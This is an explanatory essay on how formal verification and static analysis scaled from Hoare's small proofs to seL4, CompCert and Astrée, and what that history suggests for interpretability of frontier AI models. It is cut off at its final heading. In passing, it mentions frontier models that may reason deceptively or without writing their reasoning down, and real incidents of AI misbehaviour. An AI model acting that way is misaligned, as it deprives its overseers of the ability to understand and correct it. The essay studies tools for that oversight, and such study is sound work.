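# How program verification and static analysis scaled, and what their history suggests about interpretability for frontier AI models

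## The question and the measures of scale

Formal verification and static analysis are two ways to learn what a computer program will do from its text, without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Static analysis examines code automatically to find faults or show their absence. Both began with very small programs. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces program proof to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969, whose example programs were a few lines long. Engineers now use descendants of these methods on operating-system kernels, compilers and codebases of a hundred million lines.

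Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a related aim, which is to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers don't write those computations themselves. They design a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good, and they have to find out afterwards what the network has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Most detailed explanations so far concern small models and narrow tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "substantial gap" between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning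 or deception in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

Tools for analysing programs grew from toy examples to industrial systems. Should we expect mechanistic interpretability to scale similarly, and if so, how fast?

Program proof did not look promising at first either, which gives some reason for hope about interpretability. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) expected program proof to be "difficult even for programmers of high caliber" and perhaps to work only for quite simple designs. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't settle the question, because tools can check a hundred million lines of code even though no person can grasp that much. The forecast depends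 partly on whether interpretability can also work without anyone understanding the whole model.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could attack directly. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgent needs, including that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. A team can drop a long-term project because more urgent work comes up, so these shifts are weak evidence that the teams had given up on scale or that the earlier work would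 have failed.

### What the methods look like in use

*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a short C program that runs correctly unless someone starts it with exactly 42 arguments. It then reads through a null pointer, writes to memory it has already freed, and frees the same memory twice. The compiler's standard warnings flag none of these errors, and a tester would have to try exactly 42 arguments to trigger them. A static analyser that tracks which pointers may be null and which memory the program has freed can find many of these errors from the source code alone.

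One example from mechanistic interpretability is a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract the excess, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents the numbers as waves, combines them, and reads the answer off the result. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this example to show how foreign a network's solution can be, since researchers understood this one only in retrospect. They divide mechanistic interpretability into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The parts are often features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable.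 A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a piece of the computation.

Hoare illustrated formal verification with a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. The program has one loop and four assignments, and the proof that its quotient and remainder have the right relationship to x and y takes twelve numbered lines. Hoare called the proof "excessively tedious".

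### A proof of a very small program

Here is an even simpler program, which adds up the first n whole numbers.

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

Its specification is that if n is a whole number of zero or more when the program starts, then s = 1 + 2 + … + n when it ends. Hoare wrote such claims as P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes.

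Trying the program on n = 5 and n = 100 would show that it works for 5 and 100. A proof has to cover every n at once, and the loop is what makes this hard, because nobody can step through a loop that runs an unknown number of times. Hoare's way round is an invariant, a statement that stays true at a given point of a program however often execution reaches that point. For this loop the invariant is:

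s = 1 + 2 + … + i, and i ≤ n.

The proof also needs the rule for assignments, which works backwards. A statement holds after x := f if it holds before the assignment with every x replaced by f. The proof then needs three checks.

1. The invariant holds when the loop begins. With 0 for both i and s it reads "0 is the sum of no numbers, and 0 ≤ n", which is true.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves it. Going backwards over s := s + i, the statement becomes s + i = 1 + … + i, and i ≤ n. Going backwards over i := i + 1, it becomes s + (i + 1) = 1 + … + (i + 1), and i + 1 ≤ n. Take i + 1 from both sides of the equation and what remains is s = 1 + … + i, which held before the pass. The other half, i + 1 ≤ n, follows from i < n, since the loop body runs only when i < n and these are whole numbers.
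3. The invariant gives the right answer when the loop ends. The loop stops only when i < n is false. Together with i ≤ n this forces i = n, so s = 1 + 2 + … + n.

Without the condition i ≤ n, the third check fails, because we would know only that i is at least n at the end. A first attempt at an invariant is often like this, true but too weak. Finding the invariant takes thought, while nearly everything else in the proof is substitution and basic arithmetic, which a machine can do. A large program has a great many loops, and most of them need invariants that are harder to find than this one.

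The rules also show only that the answer is right if the program finishes, and Hoare was clear that they give no basis for proving that it does. Here termination is easy to prove separately, since n − i falls by one on every pass and cannot drop below zero. This gap matters in Hoare's division program, which subtracts zero from x for ever when y = 0. The theorem covers that case and is still true, because it only describes runs that end.

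Under Hoare's rules, if the first part of a program guarantees exactly what the second part requires, the two proofs combine into a proof of the whole. A programmer can also replace a subroutine with any other that meets the same specification. Compositional analysis, which analyses each part of a program once and combines the results, later used the same idea. In 1969 the rules did not yet cover arrays, files, subroutines, recursion or parallel execution, among other features, and Hoare expected pointers and jumps to cause real difficulty.

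### Why no tool can settle every question

No program can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Rice (1953) proved a more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a property concerns what programs compute (as opposed to how their text looks), and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

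Møller and Schwartzbach give a short proof that no tool can decide, for every program, whether a variable x keeps the same value throughout. The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a perfect tool existed. Take any program T and build a new one that sets x to 17, runs T, then sets x to 18. In the new program, x stays at 17 if T runs for ever and changes if T stops, so the tool would reveal whether any T stops, contradicting Turing's result. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that even when all the programs in question are guaranteed to stop, no tool can decide in every case whether a program may fail.

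The difficulty also appears in tiny programs. One example takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. By 2020 people had checked that this program stops for every starting number up to 2^68, but nobody had proved that it always does.

The theorem rules out only a method that is always right about all programs, and Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. It also does not strictly apply to a neural network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length, because a checker could in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10 to the power 47 different prompts of just ten pieces. People who build tools to check programs or networks therefore have to give something up, and they have three choices.

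Program analyses can allow false alarms, which are reported faults that cannot occur when the program runs. An analysis is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it covers, so it must raise a warning wherever it cannot rule that fault out. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool can warn about every line, but such a tool is useless. The engineering work is to issue as few warnings as possible without missing a fault.

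Tool designers can let an analyser miss some faults. Møller and Schwartzbach observe that modern analysers for real languages often give up soundness in places to be faster and more precise. When such a tool finds nothing, the program may still be faulty.

Or they can rely on a person to supply help, usually specifications and invariants. In the proof above, for example, a machine could have done the rest once it was given the invariant.

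### Five measures

People who say that verification "scaled" may mean quite different things, and a comparison with interpretability goes wrong if it mixes them up.

Size reached is the size of the largest artifact on which a method has produced a useful result. It is measured in lines of code for programs and in parameters for networks. These units can't be converted into each other, so the two fields can be compared only by how much each has grown or how far each is from the largest systems in use. Size is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit in six language models and found that the design of the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, mattered more than the number of parameters. In models with one design, which engineers had adopted for speed, the circuits sat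 in one or two components, whereas in models of comparable size with the older design they were spread out and hard to cut cleanly. Six models is a small sample, but the result gives reason to doubt any forecast that treats parameter count as a measure of difficulty.

The strength of a property is how much we know about the artifact once the property is established. "This program never uses memory it has released" is a weak but valuable property, and it can be stated for almost any C program without writing a specification. "This program returns the sum of the first n numbers" is far stronger. Interpretability claims range from "this feature is active on legal text" to "no mechanism in this model would cause it to misbehave deliberately". Sharkey and colleagues think it would take substantial progress to support the strong form of that last claim.

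The strength of a guarantee, meaning how sure we can be of the statement and which cases it covers, is a separate matter. A proof covers every input, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. A proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, can check each step of a proof. But a proof still depends on its assumptions. The one above assumes ideal whole numbers, and a machine that stores them in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, overflows at n = 65,536. Interpretability researchers mostly work from samples. They run examples, alter something inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that the field should aim instead for claims about every case within a stated domain, and that it therefore needs formal methods. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues cited proved bounds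 on accuracy for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, which had been very difficult to obtain.

Share explained is how much of the artifact's behaviour the result accounts for. It is the hardest of the five measures to state precisely because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A circuit can account for nearly all of a model's performance on one kind of sentence but almost none of its behaviour in everyday use. Sharkey and colleagues warn of "streetlight interpretability" because researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. A high share on a chosen task is therefore weak evidence of the share to expect on a task picked at random.

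An analysis requires human effort and computation. It is useful to measure these separately, because a search for invariants that once took an expert a week may later take a machine an afternoon. Both also need to be compared with what alternatives such as testing require. Hoare estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and he expected proof to become the better choice eventually because errors were growing more expensive.

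A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, establishes that the code meets a detailed specification. Facebook's analyser Infer covers tens of millions of lines, but it looks for particular kinds of fault and misses some of them. Infer handles at least a thousand times as much code, but the seL4 proof establishes a much stronger property with a much stronger guarantee, so it would be odd to call either more scalable overall.

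Interpretability has a similar split. Researchers can explain the modular-addition network in unusual detail, but it is tiny. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of a very large set. Interpretability methods had reached far larger models, but that does not by itself show that the share explained had risen. A forecast that treats growth in model size as growth in the share explained will give a date that is much too early.

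## Proofs written by people: the first verified kernel and compiler

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. Every other program on the machine depends on it, and a single fault in it can damage any of them. The specification of the summing program fits on one line, but the seL4 team needed about 4,900 lines to describe what their kernel should do. They wrote the kernel in C, with the pointers that Hoare had expected to cause real difficulty. To show that the code matched the specification, they used refinement, a way of proving a large program correct in stages.

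### How a refinement proof works

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. The seL4 proof has three levels. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) illustrates them with the scheduler, the code that decides which thread (a running task) gets the processor next.

1. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does and leaves open how. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else the idle thread, which does nothing.
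2. The executable specification fills in the method. Its scheduler goes through queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first one that is ready. It picks the idle thread only if it finds no other.
3. The C code implements the same method with pointers and arrays, for speed.

The developers wrote the middle level as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, so that they could run it on simulated hardware. A tool translated the prototype into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and the developers rewrote the prototype by hand in C.

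The team connected two neighbouring levels by defining a relation that holds between a lower state and an upper state when both describe the same situation in different detail. They then proved that whenever the lower level takes a step from a matching pair of states, the upper level can take a step that makes the states match again. As in the summing loop proof, with the relation as the invariant, it follows that if the two levels match at the start, they match for as long as the kernel runs.

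Suppose threads T1 and T2 are ready, with priorities 3 and 7, and T3 is waiting for a message. The abstract state contains the set of ready threads, {T1, T2}. The executable state contains queues, with T1 in queue 3 and T2 in queue 7. The relation between the two states requires the queues to agree with the set. The executable scheduler picks T2. The abstract scheduler may pick T1, T2 or the idle thread, so it can match that step. If a mistake let the executable scheduler pick T3, no abstract step would match, and the proof could not get past that step.

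The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the model, user programs can change anything they have access to in any way, so the theorem holds even if those programs are malicious.

The scheduler also shows how weak a specification can be. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification, although no program would ever run. The executable specification rules that out, but in general a proof cannot show that a specification describes what people want. Klein and colleagues concede this, and reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to reason about.

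The refinement proof also makes later proofs easier. Any property that can be written in Hoare's form P{Q}R holds for the C code once someone proves it of the abstract specification. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that it took 7.4 person-months to prove that programs cannot change data without authorisation. They estimate that a proof directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long. Secrecy was harder to prove because, if a specification allows either of two results, code that uses a secret to choose between them still refines the specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months.

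Most of the team's work went into proving more than 150 invariants. In the first refinement, between the two specifications, invariants took 80% of the effort and matching steps took only 20%. Some invariants are simple, such as the one that every back link in a list points to the right place. The hardest connect distant parts of memory. For example, if a permission to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve this invariant, including operations that have nothing to do with replies.

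### From 320 lines to 8,700

Researchers had tried to verify kernels long before seL4. The UCLA Secure Unix project of the late 1970s also used refinement. In five person-years its team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and found, as the seL4 team did later, that invariants dominated the work. The simplifications that made verification feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower. Bevier completed the first proof of a kernel's code at the end of the 1980s, for KIT, a highly idealised kernel of 320 assembly instructions.

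seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, about 27 times the length of KIT, and it ran at close to the speed of the fastest comparable kernels. That is a doubling roughly every four years over two decades. Two kernels make a poor trend line, though, and the ratio understates the growth, since a line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

CompCert, a C compiler, reached a similar scale a few years before seL4. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the machine, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) points out that a compiler is a complicated program with a simple specification: if compilation succeeds, the output must behave as the source program should. The idea of proving this goes back to 1967. CompCert translates a large subset of C through a chain of intermediate languages, and each stage has its own proof that it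 preserves the program's behaviour. Leroy used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) both to write the compiler and to prove it correct (*Formal verification of a realistic compiler*), so the proof did not have to be connected to a separate C implementation.

zoep (2026), in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, gives CompCert's size as 42,000 lines of Coq and the effort as 3 person-years. Leroy's 2011 figures are 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, presumably for a later version. The proof was five or six times as long as the compiler. For seL4 the ratio was more than twenty. The stages of a compiler can be proved one after another, whereas the operations of a kernel share the same data and can all break each other's invariants.

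### What seL4 cost

The 2009 proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code but left out 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The team also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and relied on testing for the instructions that manage the processor's caches. A later, mostly automatic proof connected the C code to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. It took about 2 person-years.

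Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years because they include different work. The table converts them into person-days per verified line, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Person-years | What the figure counts | Person-days per verified line |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The proofs specific to seL4: 8 for the first refinement, 3 for the second | 0.32 |
| 20.5 | The above, plus 9 for general tools and libraries and 0.5 for the specifications | 0.60 |
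| 22.7 | The above, plus 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel | 0.67 |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and abandoned models | 0.73 |

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives "about twelve" person-years for the kernel's own verification, close to the 11 in the table. The often-quoted 20 is the table's second row, rounded down. The choice between the two figures matters for a forecast because a second team could reuse most of the tools. The seL4 team expected a similar kernel to need 6 person-years of proof.

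The proof came to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including general libraries. That is 23 lines for every line of C in the kernel, or 27 for every verified line. The two refinement proofs alone were about 165,000 lines, or 22 per verified line. Even the lowest figure for the proof effort, 11 person-years, is five times what the team spent designing and writing the kernel.

In 2014, Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line for the 22.7 person-years, and at $127 per line for a repeat. Klein had earlier given $700 per line for 25 person-years. The amount of work is nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from the assumed cost of a person-year, roughly $140,000 in the 2014 estimate and $240,000 in the earlier one. Both estimates are below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security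 certification scheme. That level did not require a proof about the code itself. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000 per line, a misprint that the team corrected in 2014.) A verified kernel cost about five times as much as one built by good ordinary engineering, which comes with no such proof.

### What the proofs bought

Testing and student projects had found 16 faults in seL4's C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero. The team had found the flaws in the algorithms earlier, during the first refinement, which led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

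The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. The same developers worked on the verified and unverified code, so this contrast is better evidence for verification than the verified code's record alone, though they may also have left the hardest parts unverified.

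*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) put CompCert through a tougher outside test. The team built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong, so nobody had to know the right answer in advance.

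The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, and 52 more where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith avoids both kinds by analysing each program as it generates it and by inserting checks that run with the program.

In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

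At first, Csmith found bugs in CompCert too. Six were in its front end, which had no proof, and made it silently produce wrong code. In one case, CompCert evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as a comparison of unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large number and made the result false. Two further bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The proof was valid for the modelled processor but not for the real one. In that case, the assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error.

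Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, where optimisations rearrange the program, but none in CompCert's, even after six CPU-years of testing. Leroy responded to the bugs in CompCert's front end by extending the proof to cover more of it.

This result has limits. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so it could not have found faults in how CompCert handles them. GCC and LLVM also optimise more aggressively than CompCert, which creates more opportunities for bugs. John Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no wrong code. But with their optimisers switched off, GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well, with one wrong-code bug in GCC and none in Clang. The advantage of the proof was that CompCert could optimise and still produce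 correct code. Stronger evidence for the proof's value is that all the wrong-code bugs found in CompCert were in places that the proof did not cover or where its model was incomplete.

Leroy, replying to Regehr, said Csmith had also found several cases in which CompCert's back end stopped with an internal error. These did not contradict the theorem, which applies only if compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it, much as Hoare's division program satisfies its specification when it runs forever.

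### What happens when the code changes

A change to a program usually leaves its test suite usable but may invalidate its proof, since any change can break an invariant on which other parts rely. For seL4, the effort of re-verification depended less on the size of the change than on how much of the rest of the kernel it affected. Small optimisations that took a day to write took 2 to 3 days to verify. A new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to prove. But when the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of all the effort they had spent on verification until then.

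The most revealing example was a new kind of permission for replying to messages, which disappears after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled circumstances. Now it had to do so in the middle of other operations, where some of the conditions the old proof needed were false.

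Such changes take a lot of work because the amount to prove grows faster than the kernel. As a rough illustration, suppose a kernel has 50 operations and 50 invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant. That makes 2,500 things to prove. Adding 5 operations and 5 invariants raises the total to 55 × 55 = 3,025, so a kernel that is 10% larger needs 21% more proof. In practice, most of the combinations are trivial and a machine can prove them, but the hard ones also multiply if the parts of the system depend on each other.

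CompCert had similar trouble. Leroy found 64-bit integers more painful to add than inlining, an optimisation that replaces a function call with the function's body. Inlining took some work, but one general argument covered it, while 64-bit integers added cases everywhere, from the definition of C to the assignment of registers. CompCert's releases nevertheless continued steadily, and seL4's proofs have also stayed current.

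This is partly because teams choose changes with the proof in mind. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that updating the proof was significant work but sustainable, and that the team tried to pick changes that suited the kernel's existing design. Experimental features could stay unverified on a separate branch for a long time. In 2014 the verified version took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, while the fastest unverified version took 188, because re-verifying the kernel for each small gain was not worth the effort.

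### How proof grows with the statement

The seL4 records also gave researchers enough data to study how proofs grow. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which a large proof is built, with about 215,000 lines of proof from seL4 and two other large software proofs. It measured the size of each lemma's statement by the number of distinct definitions involved. Proof length grew with the square of that number, so a statement with twice as many definitions took about four times as many lines to prove. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that effort in person-weeks rises in proportion to lines of proof. If both relationships hold, effort also grows with the square of the statement's size.

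That result is worrying for anyone who wants to verify large systems, but it is weaker than it looks. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that the correlation was often much poorer until the researchers ignored definitions that appeared in a statement but not in its proof. Nobody knows for certain which definitions those are until the proof exists, although an expert might guess well. The multiplier also varied widely between projects. A broader study of about 200 Isabelle developments found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, and software proofs were prominent among the best fits. The studies measured individual lemmas, and nobody has shown that the quadratic rule applies to whole systems, although Klein and colleagues did find that seL4's specification and code grow in proportion to each other.

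### Why proved kernels stayed small

The verified part of seL4 is still about 10,000 lines long, while the source code of Linux has grown to tens of millions. Cost alone does not explain the difference. At the $127 per line that the team expected for a repeat, a kernel of 10 million lines would cost about $1.3 billion, which a large technology company could afford.

However, the effort per line would probably not stay the same for larger systems. seL4 took 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof for 7,500 lines. If effort grew in proportion to length, 10 million lines would take about 15,000 person-years. If it grew with the square of length, they would take about 20 million person-years. A real system would fall between these figures, depending on how cleanly it divides into parts. Klein expected proofs of application code to scale better than proofs of microkernels (kernels that contain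 only the most basic services), because microkernels tend to lack modularity and strong internal abstractions. Even so, he thought it infeasible at the time to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines.

Each line of a large kernel is also harder to verify. On a machine with several processors, one part of the kernel can change data while another part is using it, and seL4's multicore version still has no complete proof. The Verisoft XT project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, but gave up and demonstrated its techniques on a small idealised version. Most existing kernels also have no precise specification, so someone would have to write one and keep it up to date while thousands of programmers changed the code.

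The seL4 team worked on stronger guarantees and more types of processor. Their proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than 600,000 by 2017, while the C code stayed at about 10,000. Code size understates their progress, because by the end they had also proved security properties and connected the C code to the machine code. People wrote nearly all of these proofs. zoep calls such human effort the field's lasting bottleneck, and thinks it may be easing now that AI agents can write long proofs, including one about a compiler.

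A larger verified kernel was also less necessary than the comparison with Linux suggests, because a small kernel that reliably keeps programs apart can run a large, untrusted system that nobody has verified. Klein described a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time. It runs copies of Linux of about a million lines each, but apart from the kernel, the only component that must be trusted to keep the networks separate while the device runs is about 2,000 lines long. Boeing tried a similar arrangement on an unmanned helicopter, using seL4 to separate the critical flight software from a Linux system. A team of professional attackers had broken into the original versions of the project's test vehicles. This time they started with full control of the Linux system, but they could not get out of it to disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

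## Abstraction: replacing exact values with approximations

People had to find the hard invariants in the seL4 and CompCert proofs, but a tool can find invariants by itself if approximate ones are good enough. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of how to do this, called abstract interpretation. The tool analyzes the program using a rough description of each variable instead of its exact value. The description must cover every value the variable could have when the program runs, and it may cover others. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning that if none of the covered values can cause an error, no run of the program can either.

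How rough the description can be depends on the question. To tell whether the product of two numbers is positive or negative, we only need their signs. Signs aren't enough for addition, because the sum of a positive number and a negative one can be either. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues point out in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that intervals can settle such cases. If one number lies between 5 and 9 and the other between −3 and −1, their sum lies between 2 and 8, so it is positive.

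### A loop analysed with intervals

Miné, in *Abstract Interpretation III*, uses a loop like this one:

```
x := 0
i := 1
while i ≤ 1000 do
    x := x + 1
    i := i + 1
assert x ≤ 1000
```

The last line states a condition that should hold after the loop finishes. It does, because the loop runs 1,000 times and leaves x at exactly 1000.

An interval analysis keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each variable. At a loop, these intervals must be correct every time execution reaches the loop's test, whether from the lines above the loop or from the end of the loop body.

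| Step | i | x |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | [1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| After one pass through the body | [2, 2] | [1, 1] |
| Both paths joined | [1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Widened | [1, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| After another pass, joined with the start | [1, 1001] | [0, ∞) |

Joining two intervals means taking the smallest interval that contains both. This can add values that neither path produces. For example, [1, 2] and [5, 6] join to make [1, 6], which includes 3 and 4.

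The analysis could keep raising the upper bounds by one each round, but on many loops it would never finish. Widening forces it to stop by comparing the intervals from successive rounds and replacing any bound that is still growing with infinity. This can happen only once per bound, so the intervals soon stop changing. Another pass confirms that they cover every value the loop can produce. It also recovers an upper bound for i, because the loop body runs only when i is at most 1000 and so cannot raise it past 1001.

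No test in the program limits x, so its upper bound stays at infinity and the tool raises a false alarm that x may exceed 1000.

Even without widening, the upper bound on x would pass 1000 and keep rising forever, because the intervals don't record that i and x rise together. They allow x to be 1000 while i is still 1. The same thing happens in realistic code. In *Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, Miné analyses a loop that limits how fast a signal can change. The output always stays between −128 and 128, but its interval bound grows by 16 every round.

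### Removing the false alarm, and what it costs

The missing fact is that i − x = 1. This is true at the start, and each pass adds one to both variables, so it stays true. When the loop ends, i is 1001, so x must be 1000 and the alarm disappears.

A tool can find this fact if its descriptions include relations between variables. One such description is an octagon, a set of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is a number. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* places octagons between intervals and polyhedra in both precision and the computation they require. Polyhedra allow any linear inequality over any number of variables.

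Intervals need two numbers per variable. An octagon over n variables needs up to 2n² numbers, and the time to work out what its constraints jointly imply grows with n³. A typical flight-control program has 10,000 variables, so intervals need 20,000 numbers, while a single octagon needs up to 200 million and takes roughly a trillion steps to process. The time and memory needed for polyhedra can grow exponentially with n.

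Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues began building in Paris in 2001, does not use polyhedra, and it uses octagons only for small groups of variables that appear together in the code. On one flight-control program it built 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each. If each had exactly four, they would need about 83,000 numbers in total instead of 200 million. Only 400 of the octagons improved the result, so later runs could skip the rest.

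### Astrée on Airbus software

Astrée checks C programs for runtime errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. A program without such errors can still do the wrong thing, so their absence is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. But nobody has to write a specification, and *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) describes this as essential to the tool's success.

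The main difficulty was false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* says that general-purpose analysers typically raise them on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Airbus wanted no false alarms. Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* explains that an engineer has to trace each alarm backwards through the code, which is slow and error-prone. A real error can also hide others, because Astrée assumes that the program stops at that error.

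In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they reduced the number of false alarms. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They picked an alarm, traced it to where the analysis had lost precision, and changed the analyser. One change often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same kind of code appeared in many places.

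Some of these changes relied on facts about aircraft. The programs count outside events, and an interval analysis widens the range of such a counter to infinity, then warns that it may overflow. But the counter can rise at most once per program cycle. If each cycle takes 10 milliseconds and a run lasts at most ten hours, the counter cannot pass 3.6 million. The team added a hidden clock to the analysis, which removed these alarms.

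Intervals and octagons could not bound the output of digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new reading with earlier outputs. The output does stay within limits, but proving this requires an invariant with squared terms. For two successive outputs x and y, the invariant has the form x² − axy + by² ≤ k, which describes an ellipse. The team found this form by hand and built it into Astrée, which could then apply it to any such filter in the code. The invariant is much more complicated than the property it proves, which is only that a number never gets too large.

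On a 132,000-line Airbus program, these and other changes reduced false alarms from 1,200 to 11. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the A340's main flight-control software, also 132,000 lines long, had no runtime errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms.

Engineers at Airbus then repeated the exercise on a program of about 200,000 lines, with each run taking six hours. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, report 467 alarms on the first run. Many came from one heavily used piece of code, and the engineers could do nothing about them until Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which reduced the total to 327.

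Most of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up neighbouring entries in a table and divides by the difference between them. The entries always increase, so the difference is never zero. But Astrée had merged all the possible positions in the table, so its approximation no longer recorded which entries were neighbours. The engineers added two instructions that made it analyse each position separately, which brought the total down to 11. At least one of these was genuine, because the code checked two hardware registers and then read them again to divide by their sum, and their values could have changed in between. The engineers eventually got the number down to zero.

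The A380's flight-control software had about a million lines of code, according to Cousot (2007). IEEE CSS (2019) reports that Astrée analysed it in 14 hours with no false alarms. That is seven to eight times as much code as in the A340 result, analysed in about ten times as long, though probably on different hardware. Cousot and colleagues likewise found that running time grew roughly in proportion to code size within each family of programs. By contrast, the amount the seL4 team had to prove grew faster than the kernel.

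### How general the result was

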